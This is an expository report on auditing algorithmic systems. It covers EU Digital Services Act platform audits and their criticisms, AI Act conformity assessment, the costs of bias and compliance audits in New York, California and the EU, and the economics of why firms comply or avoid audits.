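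Applicants benefit if an employer drops a biased tool and its recruiters judge people more fairly than the tool did. But the résumé experiments described earlier found substantial discrimination by human recruiters, and Local Law 144 does not require audits of recruiters' own decisions.

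## Requiring audits by law: online platforms and high-risk AI in the European Union

New York City lets each employer decide whether the city's audit law applies to it. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) is clearer about which companies it covers, because the European Commission, the EU's executive, names the platforms and search engines that need a yearly audit. For software that helps make decisions about people, such as hiring and credit-scoring tools, the EU's separate AI Act mostly relies on vendors to assess their own products.

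### The yearly audit of large platforms

The Commission can designate any platform or search engine used each month by at least a tenth of the EU's population, or about 45 million people. It has designated Facebook, YouTube, TikTok, X and AliExpress, among others, and added ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit in August 2026, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026).

Article 37 of the DSA, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, requires the company to hire an auditor at its own expense. These are therefore commissioned audits. The article sets several conditions:

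- The auditor must not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must not do so in the 12 months after it.
- The auditor cannot do these audits for the same company for more than ten years in a row.
- The fee cannot depend on the result.
- The company must give the auditor all relevant data, let it into its premises and answer its questions.

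The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets detailed rules for audits under the DSA. The company itself checks that the auditor is independent and competent, and it may choose the firm that already audits its accounts. For each duty under the DSA, the auditor's conclusion is "positive" if the company complied, "positive with comments" if it complied but the auditor recommends improvements or questions the company's benchmarks, and "negative" if it did not comply. An auditor who cannot be reasonably sure either way must explain why.

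The auditor then gives an overall opinion in the same three terms, and a single negative conclusion makes it negative. This makes the overall opinion a crude measure. A platform with 80 separate duties and an independent 98% chance of passing on each would avoid a negative opinion only about one year in five.

A company that receives anything less than a positive opinion has one month to write a report on what it will do about the auditor's recommendations. It can reject them if it gives reasons and describes any alternative measures. It later publishes this report and the auditor's, but can remove confidential information. For a newly designated service, the first audited period starts four months after designation, and the auditor has to finish within a year of that start. The first audit of ChatGPT should therefore be complete by about December 2027.

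### How EY audited YouTube's recommender system

The accounting firm EY audited YouTube for August 2023 to May 2024, and Google (2024) published the report. The DSA requires YouTube to explain the main factors its recommender system uses to pick videos for each viewer, let users change their settings easily and offer at least one version of the system that does not use profiling. YouTube also has to assess the risks the system poses to society.

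EY relied mainly on inspection. It compared the system's documentation and code with YouTube's public explanation and found that the main factors matched. It also compared recommendations before and after changing the user settings and concluded that the settings had an effect. For the risk assessment, it read the criteria YouTube used to score the probability and severity of each risk, along with YouTube's reasons.

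YouTube passed the audit of its user controls. In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) compare this report with those on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. But they point out that EY did not measure how much the recommendations changed. A setting that replaced only one video in a hundred would also have had an effect. The researchers propose that auditors simulate users and analyse how the system responds. An auditor could, for example, give pairs of simulated users the same viewing history, change a setting for one user in each pair, and measure how far their recommendations diverge over the following weeks.

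EY also limited what readers could conclude from the pass. Its report gives no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", as Holznagel notes in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025). EY explained that algorithms may not always work as intended and may carry their programmers' biases, which Holznagel considers a reason to test them.

Other auditors assessed the same duty differently. At Facebook and Instagram, EY checked that users could find and change the setting, and its two reports are nearly identical. At TikTok, the accounting firm KPMG said it could not tell whether the settings had worked throughout the period, because it lacked evidence about all the changes to the system. KPMG gave TikTok a negative conclusion, while the platforms whose auditors admitted no such limits passed. Under the Commission's rules, an auditor should give a negative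 conclusion only when reasonably sure that the company broke the law, so KPMG arguably should have given no conclusion.

Solarova and colleagues read only the public versions of the four reports. The confidential versions may describe more thorough tests.

### Results since 2024

Nineteen services published first-round audits in late 2024. EY, KPMG and Deloitte carried out 17 of them. FTI Consulting audited X, and a smaller firm, Holistic AI, audited Wikipedia. Many of the large firms already had business relationships with the platforms, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act’s First Risk Assessments*. Every report except Wikipedia's contained at least one negative conclusion, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026).

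KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) gives the most complete count of the second round of audits, covering 23 reports. Nineteen services received a negative overall opinion. The adult site Stripchat received a positive opinion, and Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments. The auditors gave no overall opinion on Facebook or Instagram.

Conclusions on individual duties became more favourable, with the positive share rising from 72% to 79% and the negative share falling from 11% to 6%. These percentages exclude duties on which auditors reached no conclusion, so they make the audits look more complete than they were. Results also varied widely between duties.

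| Duty, second round | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people who report content what the platform decided and how to appeal | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
| Protect minors | 52% | 24% | 10% | 14% |
| Assess risks to society | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce those risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Explain the recommender system's main factors | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
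| Offer recommendations without profiling | 77% | 18% | 0% | 5% |

Auditors were most willing to fail a platform on a duty they could check against records, such as sending a notice on time. They mostly passed platforms on the vaguer duty to assess risks, but added comments. KPMG attributes the large number of comments to the law's broad and subjective wording.

In the first round of audits, between 13% and 25% of conclusions were negative, depending on the recommender duty. In the second round, none were, although auditors commented that many platforms still said too little about how much weight each factor carried. These comments concern a legal duty, because the DSA requires platforms to explain why some factors matter more than others. Platforms may have improved, auditors may have become more lenient, or both. The count comes from KPMG, itself one of the auditors, and does not show which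 explanation is right.

Overall opinions became harder to interpret. In the second round, X received a negative overall opinion even though none of the individual conclusions was negative, because the Commission had so many investigations open. For the same reason, EY gave no overall opinion on Facebook and Instagram. In the 2025 audit of Google Play (Google, 2025), some negative conclusions appear as "partial compliance", a category that is not in the Commission's rules.

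Platforms began publishing their third round of reports in late 2026, and some were still missing at the start of December. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that most companies now compare their protection of minors with guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025. FTI Consulting failed Pornhub on protecting minors for the second year running. Pornhub had again refused to verify ages across its site, and FTI rejected its argument that doing so would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy.

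### Criticisms and the auditors' replies

Critics complain that platforms largely set the standards they are audited against. In its audit of Facebook, EY used the text of the law as its criterion for each duty and added the company's own definition where one was available. For example, the DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. Facebook defined this as seven violations in a year and blocked users who reached that number for 24 hours. Holznagel could not find a case in which EY interpreted the law itself or called Facebook's interpretation inadequate. EY's contract ruled out opinions on legal interpretation.

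The auditors can cite the Commission's rules, which require them to base their criteria on the company's benchmarks. Deloitte's *Internet Regulation Updater* says that the final version of the rules dropped any suggestion that auditors could substitute their own criteria, although they can still comment on the company's. Holznagel answers that the DSA requires auditors to assess whether a platform complies with the law, and that a lower-ranking regulation cannot change this. That is a good legal argument, but the Commission shares the blame for the result because its rules are ambiguous.

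Without common benchmarks, the same audit conclusion can also mean different things. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared how auditors checked the tools that let influencers label paid content. All eight platforms passed, even though the auditors seemed to understand the duty differently and some checked it more rigorously than others.

A second complaint is that auditors depend too much on what companies tell them. The DSA bans advertising based on profiling when a platform is reasonably certain that the user is a minor. EY accepted the age Facebook's users had entered as the test of certainty. EY also reported, without giving an error rate, that YouTube sorted adults from minors with "reasonable accuracy". A platform's account of its algorithm can also be wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite a study of TikTok accounts that had never posted a comment. TikTok said it had recommended 34%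 of their videos because they had "commented on similar videos". An auditor who only checked that TikTok provided explanations would have missed the error.

Auditors also did little testing of their own. They can defend this by citing the Commission's rules, which require them to test an algorithm only if they have reasonable doubts or consider a test necessary. But under the same rules, outside warnings are grounds for doubt, and Holznagel argues that research, journalism and whistleblowers had already provided many such warnings about recommender systems. Lack of access does not explain why the auditors tested so little, because the law gave them access to code, staff and testing environments, which many independent auditors do not have.

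The Commission could revise its rules. On 4 December 2026, it invited comments on how the DSA has worked, according to *EU’s Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise* (Scott, 2026).

### When the Commission investigates the same duty

The Commission decides for itself whether a platform has broken the law, and can fine it if it has. Often its view could not be compared with the auditor's, because the auditor had left out the duties under investigation. In the first round of audits, EY reached no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties because the Commission was investigating them.

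An industry group that includes EY, KPMG, Deloitte and BDO had advised auditors to do this in many cases, arguing that the Commission might hold important evidence the auditor had not seen. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, suspects that firms also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them. Holznagel finds no legal basis for the practice. An auditor can always say what its own evidence shows and warn that the Commission may know more.

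The Commission had been investigating X's handling of risks to society since December 2023, but FTI Consulting still audited X's compliance with its duties in this area and reached negative conclusions. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, moderation and advertising affected these risks. X said it had assessed the risks from its use of data in a separate document, but never produced that document.

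X declined to follow FTI's recommendations, citing the open investigation and uncertainty about what the law required. For the second round, X hired BDO, which reached no conclusion on the duties under investigation. The ten-year limit is meant to keep auditors from growing too close to a client, but the DSA lets a client drop an auditor after one critical report. Of the original 19 services, only X and AliExpress changed auditors between the rounds.

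| Platform and duty | Auditor | Regulator |
|---|---|---|
| X, risks to society | FTI: negative in 2024. BDO: no conclusion in 2025 | The Commission was still investigating in December 2025 |
| AliExpress, risks to society | KPMG: no conclusion in 2024 | The Commission later fined it €550 million over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products |
| Temu, risks from illegal products | No published audit by December 2025 | The Commission fined it €200 million in May 2026 |
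| Facebook, tools for reporting content and appealing | EY: no conclusion in 2024 | The Commission found a breach, provisionally |
| Facebook, choice of recommender system | EY: passed in 2024 | Ireland's regulator opened an investigation in May 2026 |

The last row comes closest to a direct conflict. Campaign groups had complained that Facebook and Instagram did not keep profiling off after users turned it off. EY did not mention this problem. The Irish regulator is examining whether users can select and change their preferred recommender system, and may still find that they can.

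Auditors and the Commission seem to worry about different things. By January 2026 the Commission had sent platforms 58 formal requests for information, and recommender systems were the second most common subject, after risks to society. Auditors had just completed a round without a single negative conclusion on the recommender duties. The requests do not prove violations, but they suggest that the Commission still considered compliance an open question.

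By December 2026 the Commission had imposed €870 million in fines under the DSA, 86% of it on AliExpress and Temu. The remaining €120 million was a fine on X for breaching transparency duties, including by keeping an advertising archive that lacked essential data and was hard to use. None of the published audits of these companies appears to have been decisive in the Commission's decisions, although it also receives the confidential versions and may have used them.

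### Researchers' access to platform data

Researchers could do some of the testing that auditors leave out, using data available to them under Article 40 of the DSA. Platforms must let qualifying researchers use public data, such as posts and view counts, to study risks to society. Researchers can also apply to a national regulator for data that only the company holds. The regulator checks that the researchers need the data and can protect it, then requires the platform to provide access. Such applications became possible on 29 October 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules took effect. The rules standardise how platforms handle requests, require secure ways of working with sensitive data, and make platforms describe the data they hold so that researchers know what to ask for.

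The first route has worked badly at some of the largest platforms. The Commission provisionally found that TikTok and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had made it burdensome for researchers to request public data and often left them with partial or unreliable data, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*.

No auditor reached a negative conclusion on either route in the second round. On access to public data, 67% of the conclusions were positive, but auditors reached no conclusion for 24% of the services, mostly social media platforms under investigation. On the second route, auditors could check only whether companies had prepared procedures, because no researcher had used it during the audited period. The third round is the first that can cover actual requests.

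Even with a good supply of data, a researcher who might measure what a recommender system showed to teenagers would not be able to inspect the company's code or interview its engineers, as the auditor EY could.

### The AI Act: self-assessment before sale

The AI Act takes a different approach to systems that it classifies as high-risk. These include software for selecting job applicants, scoring borrowers, grading students and deciding who receives public benefits. The Act does not require a yearly outside audit of these systems. Before selling one, the vendor has to carry out a conformity assessment, which is a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most uses the vendor does this alone, in three steps:

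1. It checks that its own quality management meets the Act's rules.
2. It examines the system's technical documentation to judge whether the system meets the requirements on risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security.
3. It checks that the way it designed the system, and its plan for monitoring it after sale, match the documentation.

The vendor then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, the label also used on toys and electrical goods sold in the EU. An outside certifier has to take part only in some cases, including for certain biometric systems and for products that already need one under safety law, such as many medical devices.

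The vendor has to repeat the assessment if it substantially modifies the system. If the system keeps learning after sale, changes that the vendor planned and documented in advance do not count as substantial modifications. This avoids a new assessment after every routine update. But as the earlier hiring examples showed, a new set of applicants or a new cut-off can change an impact ratio even if the model stays the same.

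Monitoring after sale is supposed to catch such problems. The vendor must collect data on the system's performance throughout its life and report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days. Deployers must watch for problems and keep the system's logs for at least six months. A violation of fundamental rights, including through discrimination, can count as a serious incident. But one rejected applicant cannot see a gap in selection rates, so someone has to calculate the rates before anyone can report the gap.

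National authorities can inspect a system at any point after it goes on sale. They can demand its documentation and its training and test data. They can also demand the source code, but only if they need it to judge compliance and other methods have proved insufficient. Bodies that enforce equality law can also obtain the documentation, and can request a technical test if the documentation is insufficient. If a system breaks the rules, the authorities can order the vendor to correct it or take it off the market.

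The law allows these inspectors to see more than the auditors of New York's hiring tools can, and no vendor chooses or pays them. But most systems will reach the market without an outsider having examined them, and the public will not get a report like EY's audit of YouTube. The arrangement therefore depends on authorities having enough staff to inspect and choosing to do so. New York's weak enforcement of its hiring law suggests that relying on this is risky.

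### Which duties apply now

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for hiring, lending and similar uses, but the EU postponed them that summer in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus.

| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses, such as social scoring | February 2025 |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | August 2025 |
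| Duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for hiring, lending, education and similar uses | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2028 |

The amendments left the core duties on risk management, data and human oversight unchanged, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). But they simplified some obligations for smaller organisations and added restrictions on sexual deepfakes (ALFIE, *EU AI Act implementation*). In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and complains that the EU only gave itself more time.

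Until December 2027, a vendor can sell hiring software in the EU without a conformity assessment under the AI Act, although laws on discrimination and data protection still apply. Many products on the market by then will stay outside the high-risk rules until their vendors significantly change the design.

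## What audits cost and who pays

Companies that buy audits pay only part of the cost of checking their systems. Regulators need staff to read the reports and investigate, and researchers spend their own time assessing the audits' quality. The monitoring cost is the total of all these costs, whoever pays them. Published figures range from under $2,000 for auditing one hiring tool to trillions of dollars for one California bill, mostly because they measure different things.

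### What the money pays for

| Part of the cost | When it arises | What makes it larger |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor's fee | Every audit | More tools, deeper tests |
| Staff time | Mostly the first audit | Unfamiliar rules |
| Data preparation | Mostly the first audit | Incomplete records, or records split between vendor and deployer |
| Queries and computing | Every audit | Large models, many test cases |
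| Legal review | At the start, and when the law or the tool changes | Doubt about what the law covers |
| Repairs and re-testing | After a bad result | Faults that require a new model |
| Regulator's staff | Every year | Complaints and investigations |

Much of the work comes before the audit. When New York City's hiring law took effect, employers first had to list their recruitment software and work out which products the law covered, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York City’s AI Hiring Bias Law Creates Hurdles for Companies* (2023). Victoria Lipnic, a former acting chair of the EEOC and by then a partner at an audit firm, said an audit could take a couple of weeks, or longer if the auditor had to keep going back for data. The law holds employers responsible for the auditor's mistakes, which gives them a reason to pay a lawyer to check the report.

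Querying a simple hiring model costs very little. Large language models cost more to run, and people may have to write and label the test cases, although the sampling methods described earlier can reduce the number needed. If an audit finds a problem, the repair is strictly a cost of meeting the standard and only the re-test is a cost of monitoring, but company budgets seldom separate the two.

Few of these costs depend on how many people the tool assesses. If an audit costs $2,000, an employer that hires 20 people a year pays $100 per hire, and one that hires 2,000 pays $1.

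### The price of a New York bias audit

*Transparent flat-fee pricing*, from the small firm AI Audits USA, lists a yearly audit of one hiring tool at $1,950, and two or three tools at $3,950. Advice on repairs and a re-test together cost another $1,500, and monitoring costs $300 a month. An employer that bought all of these for one tool would pay $7,050 in a year, about 28% of it for the audit itself.

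One company's price list shows little about the market. Langley (2026), writing for the same firm in *How much does a NYC bias audit cost?*, says that large competitors commonly charge low to middle five figures for complex jobs, but the firm has an obvious interest in describing its rivals as expensive. Langley also says that estimating applicants' race or sex raises the price, although the city does not let auditors do this.

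The low price is plausible for a simple calculation. Holistic AI's *NYC Local Law 144* advertises software that lets users upload the data, run the analysis and generate the documents in three steps. An outside auditor may still have to sign off on the results. At $148 an hour, a market rate for cybersecurity consultants, $1,950 buys about 13 hours of work. That is enough time to check a clean spreadsheet and compute 23 impact ratios, but hardly enough to examine a vendor's code.

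An employer that pays more can get evidence about whether the ratios mean anything. An auditor with several weeks could recalculate them at the employer's real cut-off, separate the jobs that a pooled audit combines, and test matched pairs of applications. The auditor could also examine how the company manages the risk of bias, as *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* recommends, or try to get a biased model past the company's checks, as the Northeastern team did at pymetrics. New York's law requires none of this extra work, so an employer that only wants to comply has little reason to pay for it.

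### California's privacy rules

California has the most detailed official estimate, but most of it covers duties other than algorithmic audits. The state's privacy regulator wrote rules that require cybersecurity audits, privacy risk assessments, and notices and opt-outs for people subject to automated decisions. Its economists multiplied the hours each task would take by a wage and by the number of businesses affected.

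The cost estimates described in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) assume that a first risk assessment would take 120 hours of clerical, compliance and legal work at an average of $56.40 an hour, or $6,768. They also assume that adapting software to the automated-decision rules would take 240 to 360 hours of a programmer's time, or about $22,000 to $33,000, and that each later year would cost 15% to 30% as much as the first.

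The California Privacy Protection Agency then narrowed the rules and changed its cost assumptions. According to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, these changes cut the estimated cost to businesses over ten years from $9.7 billion to $4.8 billion. The final rules on automated decisions cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in significant decisions. The agency expects them to affect 5,233 businesses. It also removed 30% of the hours from its estimate for some cybersecurity audits, because existing law already required that work.

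Cybersecurity audits make up 71% of the final total. The automated-decision rules account for 9%, or $448 million, about $86,000 per affected business over the ten years. This covers notices, opt-outs and explanations, but not independent bias audits. The first draft would have required businesses claiming certain exemptions from the opt-out rule to evaluate their tools for discrimination. The final rules prohibit these tools from discriminating unlawfully, but no longer require the evaluation.

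### California's AB 1018

The July 2025 version of AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions, would require developers to evaluate their systems every year, give people rights to opt out and appeal, and introduce outside audits from 2030. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) collected cost estimates from public bodies that use such systems. UC Health, the University of California's hospital system, expected to spend $42 million initially and about $24 million a year afterwards. The committee thought the yearly cost across all state agencies might reach hundreds of millions of dollars.

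Each agency had to guess which of its tools the bill covered. The State Water Board thought the bill might cover Excel workbooks. The prison department said it used no automated decision systems and expected no immediate costs, but it listed COMPAS among its tools and warned of a significant cost if the bill covered them. The courts estimated a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars a year, mainly because they feared that developers would withdraw risk-assessment tools instead of complying.

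CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, opposed the bill and used these guesses to warn that it would cost four public bodies nearly $80 million. That total apparently adds UC Health's one-off cost to a year of its running costs. The estimates predate amendments of 5 September 2025, which exempted generative AI and lightened other duties, according to the California Senate's *Automated decision systems* (2025).

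For private companies, *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (Rinehart, 2025) estimated that compliance would cost $2 million to $6 million per firm over ten years. Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, based the estimate on four chatbots' answers about how many hours compliance would take and what wages to assume. The chatbots' ten-year totals ranged from $620,000 to $8.3 million per firm. Multiplied across the economy, the costs ranged from billions to low trillions of dollars. Rinehart calls the numbers rough and says the economy-wide totals include too many companies.

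The ten-year totals also appear to contain an arithmetic error. The highest first-year cost Rinehart reports is $132,000, and even twice that amount every year would total only $2.6 million over ten years. Rinehart's earlier article has a similar problem. It puts the cost of California's risk assessments at $207 million in the first year and $31 million to $62 million in each later year. Those figures add up to between $0.5 billion and $0.8 billion over ten years, but the article gives a total of $4 billion to $7 billion. If the AB 1018 totals are also about nine times too high, the range per firm would be roughly $200,000 to $700,000.

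### The AI Act and the cost of quality management

The European Commission based its cost estimates for the AI Act on *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, by Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, who did the research in late 2020. The consultancy Frontier Economics later adapted their figures for the British government. Frontier Economics' *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (2023) starts with these amounts for each high-risk product:

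- 343 hours of staff time on training data, documentation, accuracy, human oversight and information for users;
- a fifth of a full-time post and €5,500 in other spending;
- a conformity assessment, with 150 hours of preparation and €18,200 in fees for a company new to the process.

Frontier halved the first two items because AI companies already do some of this work. Its total was £33,906 per product for small and medium-sized firms and £28,252 for large firms, which it assumed were better prepared for the conformity assessment.

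These totals leave out the cost of a new quality-management system, the written procedures a company follows when it designs, tests and documents its products. The AI Act requires vendors of high-risk systems to have one. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation of technology, included this cost and estimated that a small business would pay up to €400,000. It also put the Act's cost to the European economy at more than €30 billion by 2025.

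The study's lead researchers work at CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and replied to their critics in CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021). They had estimated that compliance would add 17% to the cost of an AI system. Their critics had apparently applied this percentage to all spending on AI, although the study assumed that only about 10% of systems would be high-risk. The full 17% also applied only to companies that did not already meet any of the requirements. CEPS estimated that a new quality-management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain.

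ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* reports that Commission staff defended leaving out this cost. They said including it would be misleading because most companies making AI systems already had quality-management systems. That is a fair argument about the average company and probably right for a maker of medical devices. But a start-up selling its first hiring tool may have no such system, and for that company the omitted cost is larger than everything in Frontier's total.

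Vendors that cannot assess their own products will also have to pay an outside certifier. BSI's *Fees for Conformity Assessment* (2025) lists €6,535 for an application, €2,390 a day to assess quality management and €4,356 a day to examine the technical file, with a three-day minimum for the file. An assessment with five days on quality management and three on the file would cost about €31,600, before annual charges. BSI was still seeking official approval for this work when it published the list.

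### Why small firms pay proportionally more

Frontier assumed that small AI firms have two products each and large ones have ten. Its cost figures, combined with its 2020 revenue figures, show how differently the same rules would affect small and large firms if all their products were high-risk.

| | Average small firm | Average large firm |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | £1.8 million | £68 million |
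| Compliance cost for all products | £68,000 (3.8% of revenue) | £283,000 (0.4%) |
| The same, plus a new quality-management system at CEPS's prices | £240,000 to £362,000 (14% to 20%) | £454,000 to £576,000 (0.7% to 0.8%) |

The real difference is probably larger, since a large firm is more likely to have a quality-management system already. Intellera (2022), a consultancy that studied small firms, criticised the Commission's study for using a linear model to calculate compliance costs, which does not suit costs that are the same for firms of any size.

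Axel Voss (2022), a centre-right member of the European Parliament, argued that a quality-management system costing €400,000 would cut an average small or medium-sized firm's profit by 40%, assuming a turnover of €10 million and a profit margin of 10%. At CEPS's prices, the burden would be smaller but still heavy, with setup taking 19% to 33% of one year's profit and maintenance about 7% a year after that.

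California's figures show the same pattern. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* estimates that, after the first year, all of the agency's new privacy rules together would cost a small business $16,377 a year and a typical business $20,431. These estimates assume that a company's own staff do the work. A small company without a compliance officer may have to hire a consultant, and at $148 an hour a first risk assessment would cost $17,760, compared with the official estimate of $6,768.

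Discounts help small companies only a little. BSI takes 20% off for the smallest, whose revenue may be a hundredth of a large client's. Sharing an audit helps more. If a vendor pays $1,950 for an audit that 100 employers rely on, each employer's share is less than $20, though the result is pooled rather than specific to each employer.

### Platforms and frontier models

Large platforms pay for their yearly audits under the Digital Services Act, but most of the fees are not public. These audits cover dozens of duties, so they probably cost far more than a New York bias audit.

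For frontier models, the size of the teams gives a rough idea of what an audit costs. Apollo Research planned to have six people spend four months at OpenAI, or about 3,640 working hours. At the $91.14 an hour that California assumed for programmers, their wages would come to about $330,000. At BSI's daily rate for examining technical files, the same work would cost more than €2 million. Neither figure includes computing, which can be expensive when evaluators run advanced models for weeks. METR avoids much of that expense because the companies let it use their models for free.

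### Why estimates differ so widely

Estimates of these costs depend on how many systems the rules cover, how deeply an auditor examines each one, and how much of the work the company would do anyway. Because these factors multiply, estimates for the same company can differ widely. Suppose one analyst assumes that a company has two covered tools, that each audit costs $2,000, and that the company already does half the work. The extra cost is $2,000. Another analyst counts 40 tools, including spreadsheets, assumes $50,000 for each, and subtracts nothing for existing work. The second estimate is $2 million, a thousand times the first.

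Disagreements about audit costs can also be smaller than they look. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, cites an estimate by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that an audit costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Another group told the agency that audit costs were modest compared with the cost of developing AI. Both can be right, since $200,000 is 1% of a $20 million development budget and 40% of a $500,000 one.

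### Costs that outsiders bear

Some costs do not appear in any company's or regulator's budget, such as the hundreds of hours that Gerchick and colleagues spent collecting New York's published audits. They had to write software to extract figures from differently formatted tables, and they left out one report because it disappeared from its website before they had saved it properly. If the work took 400 hours, they spent about three and a half hours on each of the 116 audits, finding and recording figures that an auditor had already calculated. At the wage California assumed for compliance officers, those 400 hours would cost about $17,000.

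The city register that Gerchick and colleagues propose would remove most of this work if it used a standard format, and each employer would need only a few extra minutes to file its results. Without a register, every research team that wants to check the audits has to repeat the search or rely on someone else's copy.

### Who pays

The audited company usually pays. This puts the cost on the business that profits from the system, and the vendor or employer can pass some of it on to customers. It also lets the company choose the auditor, which can make the audit less honest, as the pollution trial in Gujarat showed.

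If a regulator does the checking, taxpayers normally pay, and legislatures tend to provide little. California's privacy regulator expected its new rules to add $129,035 to its running costs, or about $2.50 for each business covered by the state's privacy law. The Colorado Joint Budget Committee's *JBC Staff Fiscal Analysis* (2026) estimated that a 2026 bill on automated decisions would cost the state $46,190 in the first year and require less than half of one full-time post. The estimates for AB 1018 were higher. California's Civil Rights Department wanted eight posts and about $2.1 million a year to enforce it, including money for an outside expert.

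A levy would make companies pay for audits without letting them choose their auditors. The regulator would charge every covered company and hire the auditors itself, much as the researchers in Gujarat paid auditors from a central fund. If the levy covered 5,000 tools and the regulator audited a random tenth of them at $50,000 each, the charge would be $5,000 per tool, and each audit could be far more thorough than one costing $1,950. A flat charge would still burden small companies most, but the regulator could instead charge in proportion to revenue.

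Foundations and other donors pay for some independent work, including METR's. They can support audits that no company would commission, but they choose which subjects to fund and can stop at any time. Universities also contribute when their staff and students do the work, as in the Cornell study.

Governments can also make audits cheaper. Organisations that advised NTIA suggested a shared board to write audit standards, so that each auditor would not have to develop its own. They also suggested that governments or industry associations help with compliance. Finally, they proposed tools that let an auditor run specific queries on a company's data without obtaining all of it, which would save some of the time lawyers and engineers spend arranging access.

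## When firms and regulators pay for audits

Shared standards can make audits cheaper, but a company still has a reason to skip an audit if skipping it costs less. Regulators face a similar choice, because they could use the money and staff for each inspection elsewhere. Economists have studied both decisions for decades, mostly in work on crime, taxes and arms control.

### When compliance pays

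A company that cares only about money obeys a rule when:

cost of compliance < detection probability × total loss after detection

Complying with a law is cheaper for a company when compliance costs less than the probability of detection times the total loss, which includes the fine and any lost business. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* applies this condition to India's data protection law, using the law's maximum fine of 2.5 billion rupees and invented figures of 1 billion for lost reputation and 100 million a year for compliance. Complying is then cheaper if the probability of detection is above 2.9% (100 million / 3.5 billion). When fines are this large, the regulator's ability to detect violations matters more than the exact size of the fine.

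Under New York City's hiring law, whether an audit costs less than the expected fine for skipping it depends on how many days the city fines the employer for. Suppose the city detects one violation in 17, roughly its record on the published audits it reviewed. The maximum fine for a full year is $547,500, so an employer that ignores the law all year faces an expected fine of about $32,000, far more than the $1,950 price of the cheapest audit. But if the city fines the employer for only one day, the maximum for a first violation is $500 and the expected fine is about $29. The employer would have to use an unaudited tool for 23 days before the expected fine exceeded the price of the audit.

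These figures are only an illustration, because nobody knows the real detection probability. It is probably lower for employers that publish no audit for the city to review. The size of the fine is also uncertain because, as *Null Compliance* points out, the law does not specify whether violations are counted per tool, per applicant or per job posting.

### Why a company may prefer not to know

The formula leaves out the evidence that an audit creates, which rejected applicants can use in court. An employer can avoid creating this evidence by not ordering an audit, which Wright and colleagues call deliberate ignorance. They cite research on environmental policy that described monitoring as a "co-evolutionary race" between researchers seeking knowledge and companies trying to evade them.

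Suppose an employer thinks there is a 30% chance that an audit will find a low ratio, and that publishing such a result would make it 10 percentage points more likely to lose a $1 million lawsuit. The audit has an expected legal cost of 0.3 × 0.1 × $1 million, or $30,000. Adding the fee brings the total to $31,950, almost exactly the expected fine for ignoring the law all year. With a slightly worse tool or a slightly less active regulator, the employer would save money by skipping the audit.

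Skipping an audit can also cost an employer money, because it can be liable for an adverse impact it did not know about. An audit would give it the chance to repair the tool before anyone sues. Avoiding an audit is therefore most attractive to a company that expects a bad result and does not intend to fix the problem.

The law firm DLA Piper advises employers to consider having outside lawyers review their existing audits under legal privilege, which generally lets employers withhold such advice from an opponent in a lawsuit. This reduces the legal risk of looking for faults, and applicants benefit if the employer then fixes them. Outsiders, however, learn nothing from the private review. Legal protection would encourage employers to publish instead, but no federal body had offered any when Wright and colleagues wrote in 2024.

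### Why some companies buy audits voluntarily

A vendor may buy an audit because it helps sell the product. Suppose an audit costs $50,000 and raises the vendor's chance of winning a contract from 20% to 30%. If the contract would bring in $1 million of profit, the audit adds $100,000 in expected profit. A vendor can also show the same audit to many customers, so it often has a stronger motive to pay than any single employer does.

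This works only if customers can tell a good audit from a bad one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes two self-sustaining situations. If customers can compare products, careless vendors lose business, so every vendor has a reason to be careful. If customers cannot compare them, a careful vendor bears extra costs for no gain, so none is careful. A compulsory minimum standard can move an industry out of the second situation. The book also suggests enforcing the standard against the most visible companies first, because others tend to copy them. These predictions come from a simple model, which the book does not test on real companies.

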